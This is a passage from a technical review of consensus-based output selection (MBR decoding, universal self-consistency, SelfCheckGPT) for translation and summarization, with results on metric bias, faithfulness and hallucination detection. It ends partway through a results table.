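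Embeddings can be trained to reflect whether two responses give the same answer. Oh and Lee appended six special tokens to each response and trained only those tokens' embeddings, so that responses with the same answer would be close together and those with different answers far apart. On competition mathematics with 10 samples per problem, their method chose a response with the most common answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for word overlap and 64.2% for a random choice. It added at most 0.9% to the generation time. Training requires knowing which responses agree, which is clear when each has one answer but harder to define for summaries, since two summaries can agree on one claim and contradict each other on the next.

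### Learned quality metrics

COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people rate translations. It takes the source sentence, a candidate and a reference or pseudo-reference. A large network first turns each text into an embedding, and a much smaller one then computes a score from the three embeddings. To save time with 100 samples, Amrhein and Sennrich ran the large network on only 101 texts (the samples and the source) and then the small one on all 10,000 pairs.

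A metric that reads both texts together has to run in full for every pair. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used no more than 128 samples because of the computation needed to compare all 16,384 pairs. COMET models also accept at most 512 tokens, and MetricX, Google's learned metric, accepts at most 1,024, which makes both hard to use on whole documents.

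Measuring agreement takes even more computation if the samples come from several models. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, compare two ways of combining them. With 32 samples from each of four models, comparing all the samples with each other takes 16,384 comparisons, while comparing them only within each model takes 4,096. This reduction matters most if a large language model judges each pair.

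Learned metrics take more computation than word overlap, but they detect some errors that it misses. *ACES* (2023) tested this with pairs of translations, one correct and one with a known type of error. A metric scores 1 if it always ranks the correct translation higher and −1 if it never does, so a score of 0.40 means it is right for about 70% of the pairs.

| Type of error | BLEU | chrF | BERTScore | COMET-22 |
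|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Mistranslation | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Too specific | −0.84 | −0.70 | −0.19 | 0.50 |
| Contradicts common knowledge | −0.77 | −0.29 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Wrong language | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.08 |

On mistranslations, BLEU scored below 0, the score expected from random guessing. This is possible because the correct translations in such tests can share fewer words with the reference than the incorrect ones do. COMET-22 did better on most error types but barely distinguished translations into the right language from translations into the wrong one, an error that is easy to detect by measuring word overlap.

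### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. If each text implies the other, they mean the same thing. This test, called mutual entailment, lets a program group samples by meaning and choose one from the largest group, in effect taking a majority vote on meanings. Semantic entropy uses the same groups to measure how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings.

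The program can compare each new sample with one member of every existing group, which takes two checks per group. For $n$ samples, this requires $2(n-1)$ checks if they all mean the same thing and up to $n(n-1)$ if they all differ. For 10 samples, that is between 18 and 90 checks. This shortcut assumes that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. An entailment model's judgments don't always satisfy this, so the order of the samples can affect the groups.

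Entailment is good at detecting errors such as the wrong closing date, because shutting on 12 March contradicts shutting on 30 June even when the sentences look similar. But for longer texts, mutual entailment is almost as strict as exact matching. Judged by their claims, no two of the four library summaries entail each other, since B and C each leave out something that A includes. Each summary therefore forms its own group, and there is no largest group.

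One-way entailment can break the tie, but the result depends on which direction is used. The table gives the consensus score for each direction, counting each summary as entailing itself.

| Candidate | Share of the four summaries that the candidate entails | Share of the four summaries that entail the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 |

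Scoring each candidate by the summaries it entails puts A first but misses additions. A would still entail B and C, and get the same score, if it also contained an invented sentence about the architect. Scoring each candidate by the summaries that entail it penalizes an invented sentence, because no other summary supports it, but misses omissions. As a result, B and C tie for first, and A, the complete summary, scores no higher than the one with the wrong date.

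### Asking the model to choose

In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) used the model itself instead of a comparison function. They put eight samples into one prompt and asked the model that had written them to select the response most consistent with the majority. The method works for any kind of text and needs one extra request instead of $n^2$ comparisons.

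When Google's PaLM 2-L chose the most consistent of its own summaries of government reports averaging 7,900 words, the chosen summaries scored 40.2 ROUGE-1 points against the human summaries, compared with 38.5 for a random sample. Asking for the most detailed summary instead raised the score to 42.4, so part of the original gain may come from a preference for detail and not from agreement. Chen and colleagues also tested questions that invite popular misconceptions. An automatic judge rated 67.7% of the chosen answers as truthful, compared with 62.9% of random ones. The order of the samples made little difference, with a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points over five random orders.

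The model has to read every sample again. Oh and Lee found that rereading 10 samples added 7% to 18% to the generation time and 8% to 20% to the memory use. Adding samples doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics fell when they increased the number of samples from 8 to 16. They attribute this to the longer prompt and to language models' imperfect counting.

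Later tests with smaller models were less favorable. On news articles, Ontalvilla and colleagues found that the small Llama model's choices scored 28.2 to 28.8 ROUGE-1 points, below the 29.2 of a random sample. Oh and Lee checked how often the chosen response had the most common answer. On competition mathematics, it did 72.2% of the time for the small Llama model, compared with 64.2% for random choices, and 91.1% of the time for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 83.7% for random choices.

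Some of these departures from the majority are improvements, because the model may recognize a correct answer that most samples miss. But the choice then no longer measures agreement. The method also doesn't return a score, so a user can't tell whether seven of the eight samples agreed or only three.

### When most samples are right and the chosen text is wrong

ROUGE-1 ranked a library summary with the wrong date first, even though most samples had the right one. Amrhein and Sennrich found the same failure in real translations. They trained small models to translate between German and English, drew 100 samples for each of about 1,000 news sentences in each direction, and used several comparison functions to choose among them. When they read the translations selected by COMET, they found several with wrong numbers or names that most of the samples had right. One gave 1980 as the year a musician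 left a band, where the source had 1970.

To measure how common number errors were, the study compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source. The score in the table is an $F_1$, which is 100 if the two sets are identical. The study tested two versions of COMET, from 2020 and 2021.

| Translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.2 | 93.5 |
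| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Chosen with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Chosen with COMET, 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Chosen with COMET, 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| Chosen with COMET, 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 |

Even the human translations score below 100 because the program counted "fifteen" for "15" as a mismatch, so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the mismatches by hand. For both directions combined, 4.6% of the numbers were actually wrong with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, compared with 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 COMET.

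A large majority of correct samples doesn't prevent this. Suppose that a wrong number lowers the comparison function's score for two otherwise unchanged texts by $\delta$. A candidate with a wrong number then loses $\delta$ from its consensus score if all the pseudo-references have the right one, and less if some of them share its error. More samples or stronger agreement can't raise the penalty above $\delta$, so the candidate still wins if its wording gains it more than that.

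Amrhein and Sennrich estimated the size of this penalty for the 2020 COMET by changing one detail at a time in a human translation and scoring it against the same 100 samples. Changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, a name by 0.068, and an ordinary noun by 0.232. Using a second professional translation instead of the first shifted the score by an average of 0.111 up or down, three times as much as a wrong number, so ordinary variation in wording can easily outweigh such an error. Errors in the samples only partly explain the small penalty for a wrong number, which was still just 0.068 when human translations served as the references.

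Retraining COMET helped only partly. Amrhein and Sennrich took about 61,000 translations, inserted errors into their numbers and names, lowered their ratings and added them to COMET's training data. The retrained metric's number score for German to English rose from 90.3 to 92.7, above chrF++ but still below BLEU. It still penalized a changed digit much less than a changed letter in an ordinary noun. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language network inside COMET gives different numbers very similar embeddings, which later training can't easily undo. *BLEU Meets COMET* (2023) also reports a partial improvement. Training on artificial errors raised COMET's overall score on the ACES tests from 9.8 to 11.7.

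These results concern early versions of COMET and small translation models, whose random samples contained many errors. Newer metrics detect more types of error but still miss some important ones. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tested several of these newer metrics.

 

MetricX-24, the 2024 version of Google's metric, was the most sensitive to errors overall. Both MetricX-24 and XCOMET, a larger successor to COMET, reliably detected mistranslated words, while COMET, chrF and BLEU did not. No metric reliably detected a wrong tense, title or rank, and MetricX-24 did not penalize output in modern Chinese instead of English.

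*REBEAL* (2026) reports that none of the metrics it tested detects a translation in which one name replaces another. Such a sentence reads well, so only a comparison with the source can expose the error. This comparison is hard to automate with simple rules. A program given the source, the translation and the marked error recognized all 21 name errors in translations from English to Russian, but none of 55 in another set.

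### Metric bias

A metric used to choose a text is also a poor measure of that text's quality. Its scores depend partly on real quality and partly on the metric's errors, so the highest-scoring of 128 candidates is likely to be one whose score is too high. Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias. The chosen text improves far more on the metric used to choose it, and on similar metrics, than it does in quality. Müller and Sennrich had already found that chosen translations inherit the comparison function's biases in length and word frequency.

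Kovacs and colleagues drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro for 14 language pairs and chose among them with many metrics. The table shows average scores for three of these metrics and for greedy decoding. Lower is better for MetricX and higher for the other two.

| Chosen by | MetricX | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
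| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric's best score goes to the translations selected with it. Selecting with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by more than half, but the same translations scored worse than greedy decoding on the other two metrics.

Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen with a single metric were generally no better than greedy ones. In a few cases, such as Chinese to English translations chosen with MetricX, they were significantly worse, even though they had scored higher on other learned metrics. The chosen translations were often more fluent in widely spoken languages but less accurate in most language pairs. Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from fluency,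 which recent models achieve without MBR. Only one person rated each translation, so small differences are uncertain.

In one example, from a Chinese customer review, a seller is asked whether an order has shipped and answers that it hasn't yet and can go out in the afternoon. Both MetricX and XCOMET selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. When scoring against the human reference, XCOMET gave this translation 1.000 and the alternatives 0.997 to 0.999, so it barely distinguished a serious error from a correct translation.

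Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. A combination that included both learned metrics and word overlap produced significantly better translations than greedy decoding, according to the human raters, and was the best system in five of the six language pairs. This is probably because different metrics overrate different texts. For example, COMET-22 gave the out-of-stock translation a low score, and the combined ranking chose a correct one.

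Running many metrics on every pair takes a lot of computation. One version reduces this by first scoring each candidate against the source, keeping the best 32, and comparing only those with each other, which lowers the number of comparisons per metric from 16,384 to 1,024.

When one metric is used to choose an output, grading that output with a related metric doesn't remove the bias. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025), using COMET to choose among 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing with BLEURT, another learned metric, whose scores tend to agree with COMET's, also distorted the COMET scores. Choosing with a language model as the judge likewise raised the ratings that model gave but lowered the scores from translation metrics.

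Pombal and colleagues propose a way to correct a metric's scores for translations that were chosen using that metric. They train a program on translations chosen without the metric to predict its score from the scores of many other metrics, then use the prediction in place of the metric's own score. On a 2024 test set with human ratings, the corrected scores ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction gives a better estimate of quality but doesn't change which text MBR decoding picks.

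In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to improve how MBR decoding chooses an output. With 256 samples per sentence from a small English-German model, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points but lowered BLEU by 0.5. MBR decoding already computes a table of scores, with a row for each candidate and a column for each pseudo-reference. Their method approximates this table by the sum of one to three simple patterns, each of which multiplies one number per candidate by one number per pseudo-reference. This mostly removes unusually high scores for single pairs. The method then averages the smoothed rows as usual.

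When BLEURT was the comparison function, keeping a single pattern lowered the BLEURT score by 1.0 point and raised BLEU by 0.6 and COMET by 0.1. The smoothing did not help when BLEU was the comparison function. Soetedjo and colleagues measured these gains with automatic metrics, and BLEURT and COMET share some biases, so the rise in BLEU is better evidence that the choices improved. Even after that rise, BLEU was 0.8 points below its level without MBR decoding.

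## Does choosing the most agreed-upon text make translations and summaries more faithful?

Choosing by consensus removes many outputs that have almost nothing to do with the source. The evidence that it removes smaller errors, such as a wrong date in an otherwise good summary, is weaker. In several experiments, plain decoding or a direct check against the source did better. Most of the evidence comes from automatic metrics, so it matters whether the same metric was also used to choose the output.

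### Translations unlike all the others

Beam search sometimes finds highly probable translations that are useless because they are far too short, repeat the source sentence untranslated, or are fluent but unrelated to the source (hallucinations). Müller and Sennrich reasoned that such texts are unlike the other probable translations, so in a pool of samples they should get low consensus scores and not be chosen.

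They first tested this by training translation models on data in which the "translation" of some sentences was just a copy of the source sentence. When about 10% of the training pairs were copies, beam search returned a copy for about 50% of the test sentences, and MBR decoding did so for fewer than 10%. With between 5% and 25% copies, MBR decoding gave much better translations than beam search, scoring more than 10 BLEU points higher from Arabic to German. With very few copies, the two methods were about equal.

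A simplified calculation shows why the methods differ so much. Suppose 10% of a model's samples are exact copies of the source and the other 90% are translations, all different. Two translations have an average similarity of 0.4, and a copy has nothing in common with any of them. No single translation is as probable as the copy, so a search for the most probable text finds the copy. But the copy's consensus score is only 0.10, while a typical translation scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If copies make up a share $c$ of the samples and translations have an average similarity of $s$, the copy wins only when

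$$c > (1-c)\,s, \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With $s = 0.4$, the threshold is 29%, so a wrong text that a model repeats word for word can be selected even if it makes up less than a third of the samples. The threshold is below half because copies match each other perfectly, while good translations match each other only in part.

Müller and Sennrich call the copying test artificial because copies are easy to remove from training data. In a second, more realistic test, they trained a German-English model on medical texts and applied it to software texts, laws, subtitles and the Koran. MBR decoding scored higher than beam search on two of the four unfamiliar domains. Hallucinations had lower consensus scores than other samples, and MBR decoding produced fewer of them than beam search or a single random sample did. On familiar kinds of text, MBR decoding approached the quality of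 beam search as the number of samples grew, but did not exceed it.

This test counted a translation as a hallucination only if its chrF score against the human reference was below 0.01, meaning the two shared almost no character sequences. A translation with a wrong name or a missing "not" would score far above that. The result is therefore good evidence that consensus removes complete failures, but it provides no evidence about whether consensus removes smaller errors like these.

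MBR decoding also kept two biases that can affect faithfulness, the first of which concerns length. From German to French, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens, random samples 20.0 and beam search 19.6. Depending on the comparison function, the average for translations chosen by consensus ranged from 18.0 tokens, with a version of chrF that emphasizes precision, to 20.9, with one that emphasizes recall. Müller and Sennrich tried to balance precision and recall by scoring each pair in both directions, but the chosen translations were still shorter than the human ones.

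The other bias is toward common words. MBR decoding used common words too often, though less so than beam search, while random samples used rare words about as often as people do. A rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that contains it matches few others on that word. This could make the output less faithful when the rare word is the most precise one, as with a technical term.

### What human raters found

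Human ratings avoid judging a translation with the same metric that selected it. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021), professional translators marked the errors in translations between English and German and weighted them by severity. MBR decoding with BLEURT produced fewer or milder errors than beam search, and the difference was significant from English to German. With chrF or YiSi, a measure based on embeddings, MBR decoding ranked below beam search in at least one direction. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023) confirmed the advantage of BLEURT on four language pairs with 1,024 samples per sentence, regardless of the sampling method. BLEU scores, however, were higher for beam search in every comparison.

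Those ratings combine errors of meaning with errors of style and grammar, so a translation can get a better total without being more faithful. In the study by Kovacs and colleagues, for example, human raters found Gemini's translations less accurate in most language pairs when a single metric was used to choose them.

An alternative is to score each candidate against the source sentence and ignore the other samples. This takes only $n$ comparisons for $n$ candidates, but it is also subject to metric bias. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), choosing with a single source-based metric raised the COMET score, but expert raters judged the translations to be worse. Methods that combined several metrics did better. From English to Russian, they produced about half as many wrongly chosen words as the baseline, with or without MBR decoding as a further step.

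Source-based selection also works with larger models. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used an automatic quality estimator to pick the best of $N$ translations from Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For languages with plenty of training data, this improved translations at every model size, and a small model that generated many candidates could match a larger model that generated one. But for the same amount of computation, a larger model was generally the better choice.

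*Ladders in Chaos* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of generating candidate translations of English texts with Qwen3-32B: drawing 30 independent translations of each text, or asking the model 30 times in one conversation to translate it again for a better version. Wu and colleagues then used a source-based metric to select the best candidate from each set. On average across five target languages, human raters found the selected retranslations more fluent and better in style, but the selected independent translations more accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the source text loses influence as the conversation fills up with earlier translations.

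They did not test consensus, but their result suggests that agreement among rewrites would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples, because a rewrite can carry over an error from the version before it.

### Combining consensus with a source check

The most detailed test of consensus for summaries is in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, by Soetedjo and colleagues. Their method, ConSUM, scores each candidate summary by its agreement with other samples and by a check against the source.

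1. The model writes 16 candidate summaries of an article, plus 64 separate random samples that serve as pseudo-references.

2. An entailment-based metric called MENLI compares every candidate with every pseudo-reference. Its score is the estimated probability that one text implies the other, minus the probability that it contradicts it. The average over the 64 pseudo-references is the consensus score.

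3. A source check, either FENICE or FIZZ, splits the candidate into claims and uses an entailment model to test them against the article. FENICE usually extracts three to six claims, and FIZZ many more.

4. The program standardizes both scores by subtracting the mean over the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts them on the same scale.

5. It adds the two with a weight $w$ and picks the candidate with the highest total:

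$$S = w\,Z(\text{consensus}) + (1-w)\,Z(\text{source check})$$

Soetedjo and colleagues set $w$ to 0.75, so consensus counts three times as much as the source check. They chose this weight by averaging many metrics, including MENLI, FENICE and FIZZ. MENLI contributed three scores to the average while each source check contributed only one, which favored a high weight on consensus.

Of the four summaries of the article about Aldmoor's library, summary D came first when agreement was measured by shared words, although it gives the wrong closing date. A source check that measures the share of a summary's claims that the article supports would rank D last, with a score of 0.67 against 1 for A, B and C.

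| Candidate | Consensus score, words | Standardized | Source check | Standardized | Combined, 75:25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.710 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.727 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.638 | −1.70 | 1.00 | 0.58 | −1.13 |
| D | 0.729 | 0.75 | 0.67 | −1.73 | 0.13 |

D drops from first to third place, and B now ranks first. B is faithful but doesn't mention the council's vote. The source check can't help A because it only tests the claims a summary makes and doesn't measure completeness. C is also free of errors but ranks below D because its wording differs more from the rest.

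### What ConSUM changed

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the method on two collections of news articles, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries run to several sentences and often copy from the article, while XSum summaries are single sentences in new words. Three older models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, each trained to summarize, produced candidates by random sampling that excludes tokens with a probability below 2%, and by diverse beam search, which returns 16 different texts by penalizing parallel searches for using the same words. A fourth model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, used only random sampling.

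FIZZ is the most useful published score for judging selection by consensus, because neither selection by consensus nor selection by FENICE used it. The table gives average FIZZ scores, where a higher score means that the article supports more of the summary. "Plain decoding" is the summary that each method returns without selection.

| Articles | Candidates | Plain decoding | Consensus alone | FENICE alone | FENICE and consensus |
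|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Random samples, three older models | 39.4 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Diverse beam search, same models | 68.4 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama-3 samples | 25.0 | 24.7 | 31.1 | 28.5 |
| XSum | Random samples, three older models | 16.9 | 26.2 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| XSum | Diverse beam search, same models | 25.1 | 22.9 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
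| XSum | Llama-3 samples | 22.1 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 24.4 |

Consensus alone raised the score only for random samples from the older models. It lowered the score for beam search candidates and made little difference for Llama-3. FENICE alone had the highest score in every row, and adding consensus to it lowered the score each time.

The table somewhat favors FENICE, because FIZZ works on the same principle and probably shares some of its errors. MENLI similarly favors consensus, because it was also used to make the consensus choice. Choosing among random samples by consensus lowered MENLI's estimate of the average probability that a summary of an XSum article contradicts the human-written one from 31% to 18%, while choosing with FENICE lowered it to 24%. These estimates also rely on XSum's human-written summaries, which Maynez and colleagues showed are full of unsupported details.

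UniEval, which measures general quality and consistency and was not used to choose any summaries, gives little evidence that consensus helps on CNN/DailyMail. Choosing by consensus alone changed the UniEval score by less than half a point in all three settings. Choosing by FENICE alone raised it from 81.4 to 85.2 for random samples and hardly changed it in the other two settings.

How much consensus helps depends on the method it replaces. A single random sample from one of the older models is often poor, so choosing the sample that agrees best with the rest is an easy improvement. Beam search already avoids most of the odd texts that consensus would remove. On CNN/DailyMail, plain beam search did much better than consensus among random samples, with a FIZZ score of 68.4 compared with 47.3.

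T5 accounts for part of that gap. Its beam search summaries averaged 21 tokens, compared with 89 for its random samples, and a short summary has fewer claims to get wrong. But the gap is nearly as large for BART, whose summaries were about 80 tokens long in both settings. BART scored 66.4 with plain beam search and 46.6 with consensus among random samples.

Choosing by consensus lowered scores more when the beam search candidates varied more. With the full penalty for repeating words, consensus alone lowered the CNN/DailyMail score from 68.4 to 60.6. With a weaker penalty and, for two of the models, half as many candidates, it lowered the score from 72.8 to 68.7.

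Errors in the pseudo-references don't seem to explain the lower scores, even though these random samples contained more errors than the beam search candidates. *Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency*, a shorter paper on the same method by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, reports that consensus lowered BART's FIZZ score to 56.5 when its 16 candidates served as their own pseudo-references, about the same as the 56.6 with the 64 random samples. For Llama-3, using the separate set raised the score slightly, from 23.3 to 24.7, but this was still no better than plain decoding.

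Another possible reason is the direction of the entailment test. With ConSUM's settings, the test checks whether the candidate entails the pseudo-reference, so it misses additions in the candidate. Soetedjo and colleagues found a slight tendency for longer summaries to get higher MENLI scores, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The candidates often included a much better summary than any method picked. Selecting the random sample with the highest FIZZ score for each CNN/DailyMail article would have given an average score of 84.2. Metric bias inflates this figure, but selecting by consensus probably still missed the best candidates.

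Consensus can select a summary that misstates the article, as an example in the paper shows. The article describes a baby rescued after an earthquake in Nepal. The father called the army, and soldiers searched for the baby and freed it the next morning, after it had been trapped for 22 hours. In the summary chosen by consensus alone, the father searches for 22 hours before he calls the army. The combination of FIZZ and consensus also chose a summary with this error, even though a check against the article made up a quarter of its score. The combination of FENICE and consensus chose a summary that correctly says the baby was trapped for 22 hours.

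### How readers rated the summaries

Soetedjo and colleagues also collected human ratings for 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. For each article, three online workers rated five summaries from 1 to 5. BART generated the summaries with diverse beam search, the setting in which choosing by consensus alone had lowered the FIZZ score from 66.4 to 56.6.

| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
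| Written by a person | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.87 |
| Plain decoding | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.71 |
| Consensus alone | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.66 |
| FENICE and consensus | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.73 |
| FIZZ and consensus | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |

"Factuality" here means agreement with the article. Consensus alone scored 0.05 below plain decoding, and the FENICE combination scored 0.08 above it. These differences are too small to establish much with 50 articles, and Soetedjo and colleagues report no significance test for them. All the machine summaries scored close to the top of the scale, which left little room for improvement. The large drop in FIZZ scores hardly shows in the human ratings. The raters may have missed errors, but it is equally possible that FIZZ exaggerated the drop.

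The reported agreement among the raters, a rank correlation of 0.70, is higher than a typical pair of raters would show, because the calculation used only the two raters who agreed most on each article.

The raters did not see summaries chosen by FENICE alone, so the study can't show whether consensus contributed to the best result. In the automatic scores for the same setting, FENICE alone had a FIZZ score of 64.2 and the combination 61.9, both below the 66.4 of plain decoding. In the human ratings, consensus most clearly improved informativeness, from 4.19 to 4.31, which is plausible because comparing summaries with each other rewards covering what the others contain.

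### Whole documents

A long text makes agreement harder to measure, because two good versions can divide or order their sentences differently. Jinnai (2025), in *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport*, addressed this by comparing documents sentence by sentence. Let $h_1,\dots,h_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_k$ be the sentences of two documents, and let $u_s$ be a comparison function for single sentences with values from 0 to 1. The score for the two documents is

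$$u(h,y) = 1 - \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\bigl(1-u_s(h_i,y_j)\bigr)$$

Each sentence of the first document has a weight of $1/m$, and each sentence of the second has a weight of $1/k$. The program minimizes the total mismatch by adjusting $\gamma_{ij}$, the weight matched between sentences $i$ and $j$. For example, "I like cats and dogs" can match half its weight with "I like cats" and half with "I like dogs". A method that pairs each sentence with only one other would leave out one of the two shorter sentences.

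Jinnai sampled 32 translations of each English document from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and rated the chosen ones with a large version of MetricX, rescaling the scores so that higher is better.

| Chosen by | Into Japanese | Into German |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 61.6 | 79.1 |
| Consensus, SentBERT (embeddings) | 56.3 | 78.7 |
| Consensus, COMET-22 | 60.6 | 80.9 |
| Consensus, smaller MetricX on the whole text | 68.8 | 82.0 |
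| Consensus, smaller MetricX with sentence matching | 68.1 to 75.3 | 80.8 to 83.8 |

The last row covers several versions of the matching. For translations into Japanese, consensus beat beam search only when a version of MetricX was used both to choose the translation and to grade it, so metric bias may explain much of that gain. The grading also used sentence matching, which favors the last row. BLEU, which was not used to choose the translations, was 7.8 with beam search, 10.0 with ordinary consensus, and at most 9.8 with the versions of sentence matching that Jinnai tested on it. For German, ordinary consensus and the best of these versions both scored 18.4, and beam search scored 17.4. These results suggest that consensus improved whole-document translations somewhat, but they do not show whether sentence matching improved them further.

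Llama also tended to shorten the documents. Its Japanese versions averaged 642 characters, compared with 861 for the human translations, and some were less than a third as long as they should have been. If most samples leave out the same passage, including it does not increase a candidate's agreement with them.

Sentence matching ignores the order of sentences, so it can miss an error that a reader would notice. Jinnai gives an example of two texts that contain the same three sentences in a different order. The third begins with "He", which refers to whichever of two men was mentioned last. The texts therefore mean different things, but the function treats them as identical. Computing the scores also took more than four times as long as ordinary MBR decoding.

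The same study also tested summaries and image captions, again with automatic metrics only. For simplified summaries of Japanese Wikipedia articles, ROUGE rose from 16.4 with beam search to 25.4 with consensus and 26.6 with sentence matching. For news summaries, it rose less, from 16.3 to 17.6 and 18.2, respectively. For detailed image captions, consensus raised a word-matching score by up to 1.7 points on two of three collections and made little difference on the third. These gains in shared wording don't establish that the summaries or captions contained fewer false statements.

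The kind of text may matter less than one would expect. Sakai and colleagues varied the weight of each direction of comparison in MBR decoding for translation, summarization and image captioning. With a given comparison function, performance changed in much the same way across all three tasks. However, they used the same metrics to choose and grade outputs, and did not test faithfulness.

### Samples from several models

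If one model's samples share an error, adding samples from other models might keep that error out of the chosen text. Daheim and colleagues tested this with four versions of Gemma-2B from separate training runs. All the methods used MBR decoding with the same number of comparisons, so that any gain would not come from extra computation.

For English-to-German translations, a score used to detect hallucinations rose from 83.5 with one model to 84.2 with four. For XSum summaries, the result depended on how the samples were combined. An ordinary single model scored 27.5 on FactCC, an automatic check of a summary against its article. Comparing all four models' samples with each other gave 27.4, while comparing samples only within each model and then adding up the scores gave 32.9. A single model trained with the same special method as the four scored 23.6. That is 3.9 points below the ordinary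 model, a difference nearly as large as the 5.4-point gain from the better way of combining models.

Daheim and colleagues also combined models from different companies, including Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2. For German to English, a single model with 10 samples scored 24.6 BLEU on average, while three models with 10 samples each scored 29.1 when the program compared all 30 texts. The gain could come from different models making different errors, but also from the larger pool or from one model being better than the average. For XSum, ROUGE-1 rose from 27.0 to 28.3 in the same comparison, but Daheim and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for it.

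Their experiments also support using random samples to decide which translations to withhold. Translations with high consensus scores among random samples were better on average, even when all the samples came from one model. The scores were useless for this purpose when they were computed from a single model's beam search results, because beam search returns similar texts whether or not they are right.

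## Can agreement show which statements in a text are false?

A consensus score applies to a whole text, so it doesn't show which statements are false. One sampled biography may have the right birthplace and the wrong date of birth, while another has the reverse. Choosing either one keeps an error, but a program can check each birthplace and date against the other samples.

Even a sentence is often too large to check as a single unit. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write biographies and used a language model to grade them against Wikipedia. The grader classified 72% of the claims as correct but only 46% of the sentences. The biographies had about five claims per sentence, and one error can make a whole sentence wrong.

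Agreement helps find false claims. In the same study, the best methods ranked a true claim above a false one 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and subject. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the methods still miss many errors and cast doubt on many true statements.

### Checking each sentence against more samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced a method that scores each sentence of a model's text by how well other samples from the same model support it. The model writes the text at temperature 0, then 20 more samples for the same prompt at temperature 1. If the model has learned about a person, the samples should repeat the same facts, and if it is inventing details, they should differ. The method needs neither a database nor access to the model's probabilities.

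Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples:

- BERTScore finds the most similar sentence in each sample and averages the similarities.
- Question answering uses one program to write multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another to answer them, from the original text and from each sample. Different answers count against the sentence.
- Word counting finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the texts.
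- Entailment estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- Prompting asks ChatGPT whether each sample supports the sentence, yes or no.

Word counting takes the least computation, but the four summaries of the article about Aldmoor's library show how it can go wrong. Summary D gives the closing date as 12 March, and "March" appears in no other summary, so the method would flag it. But it would also flag "take", which appears only in summary B, even though B correctly has the school "take" the books. With 20 samples, ordinary synonyms recur more often and cause fewer false alarms.

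GPT-3 wrote the 238 test passages, which are in the style of Wikipedia and mostly about people. Annotators judged 1,908 sentences and found 40% entirely invented, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that deserve the flag, averaged as the method flags more and more sentences. Flagging at random scores the share of all sentences in the data that deserve it. The last column gives the correlation with human judgments of whole passages.

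| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation, whole passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | none |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.5 | 50.5 | 0.58 |
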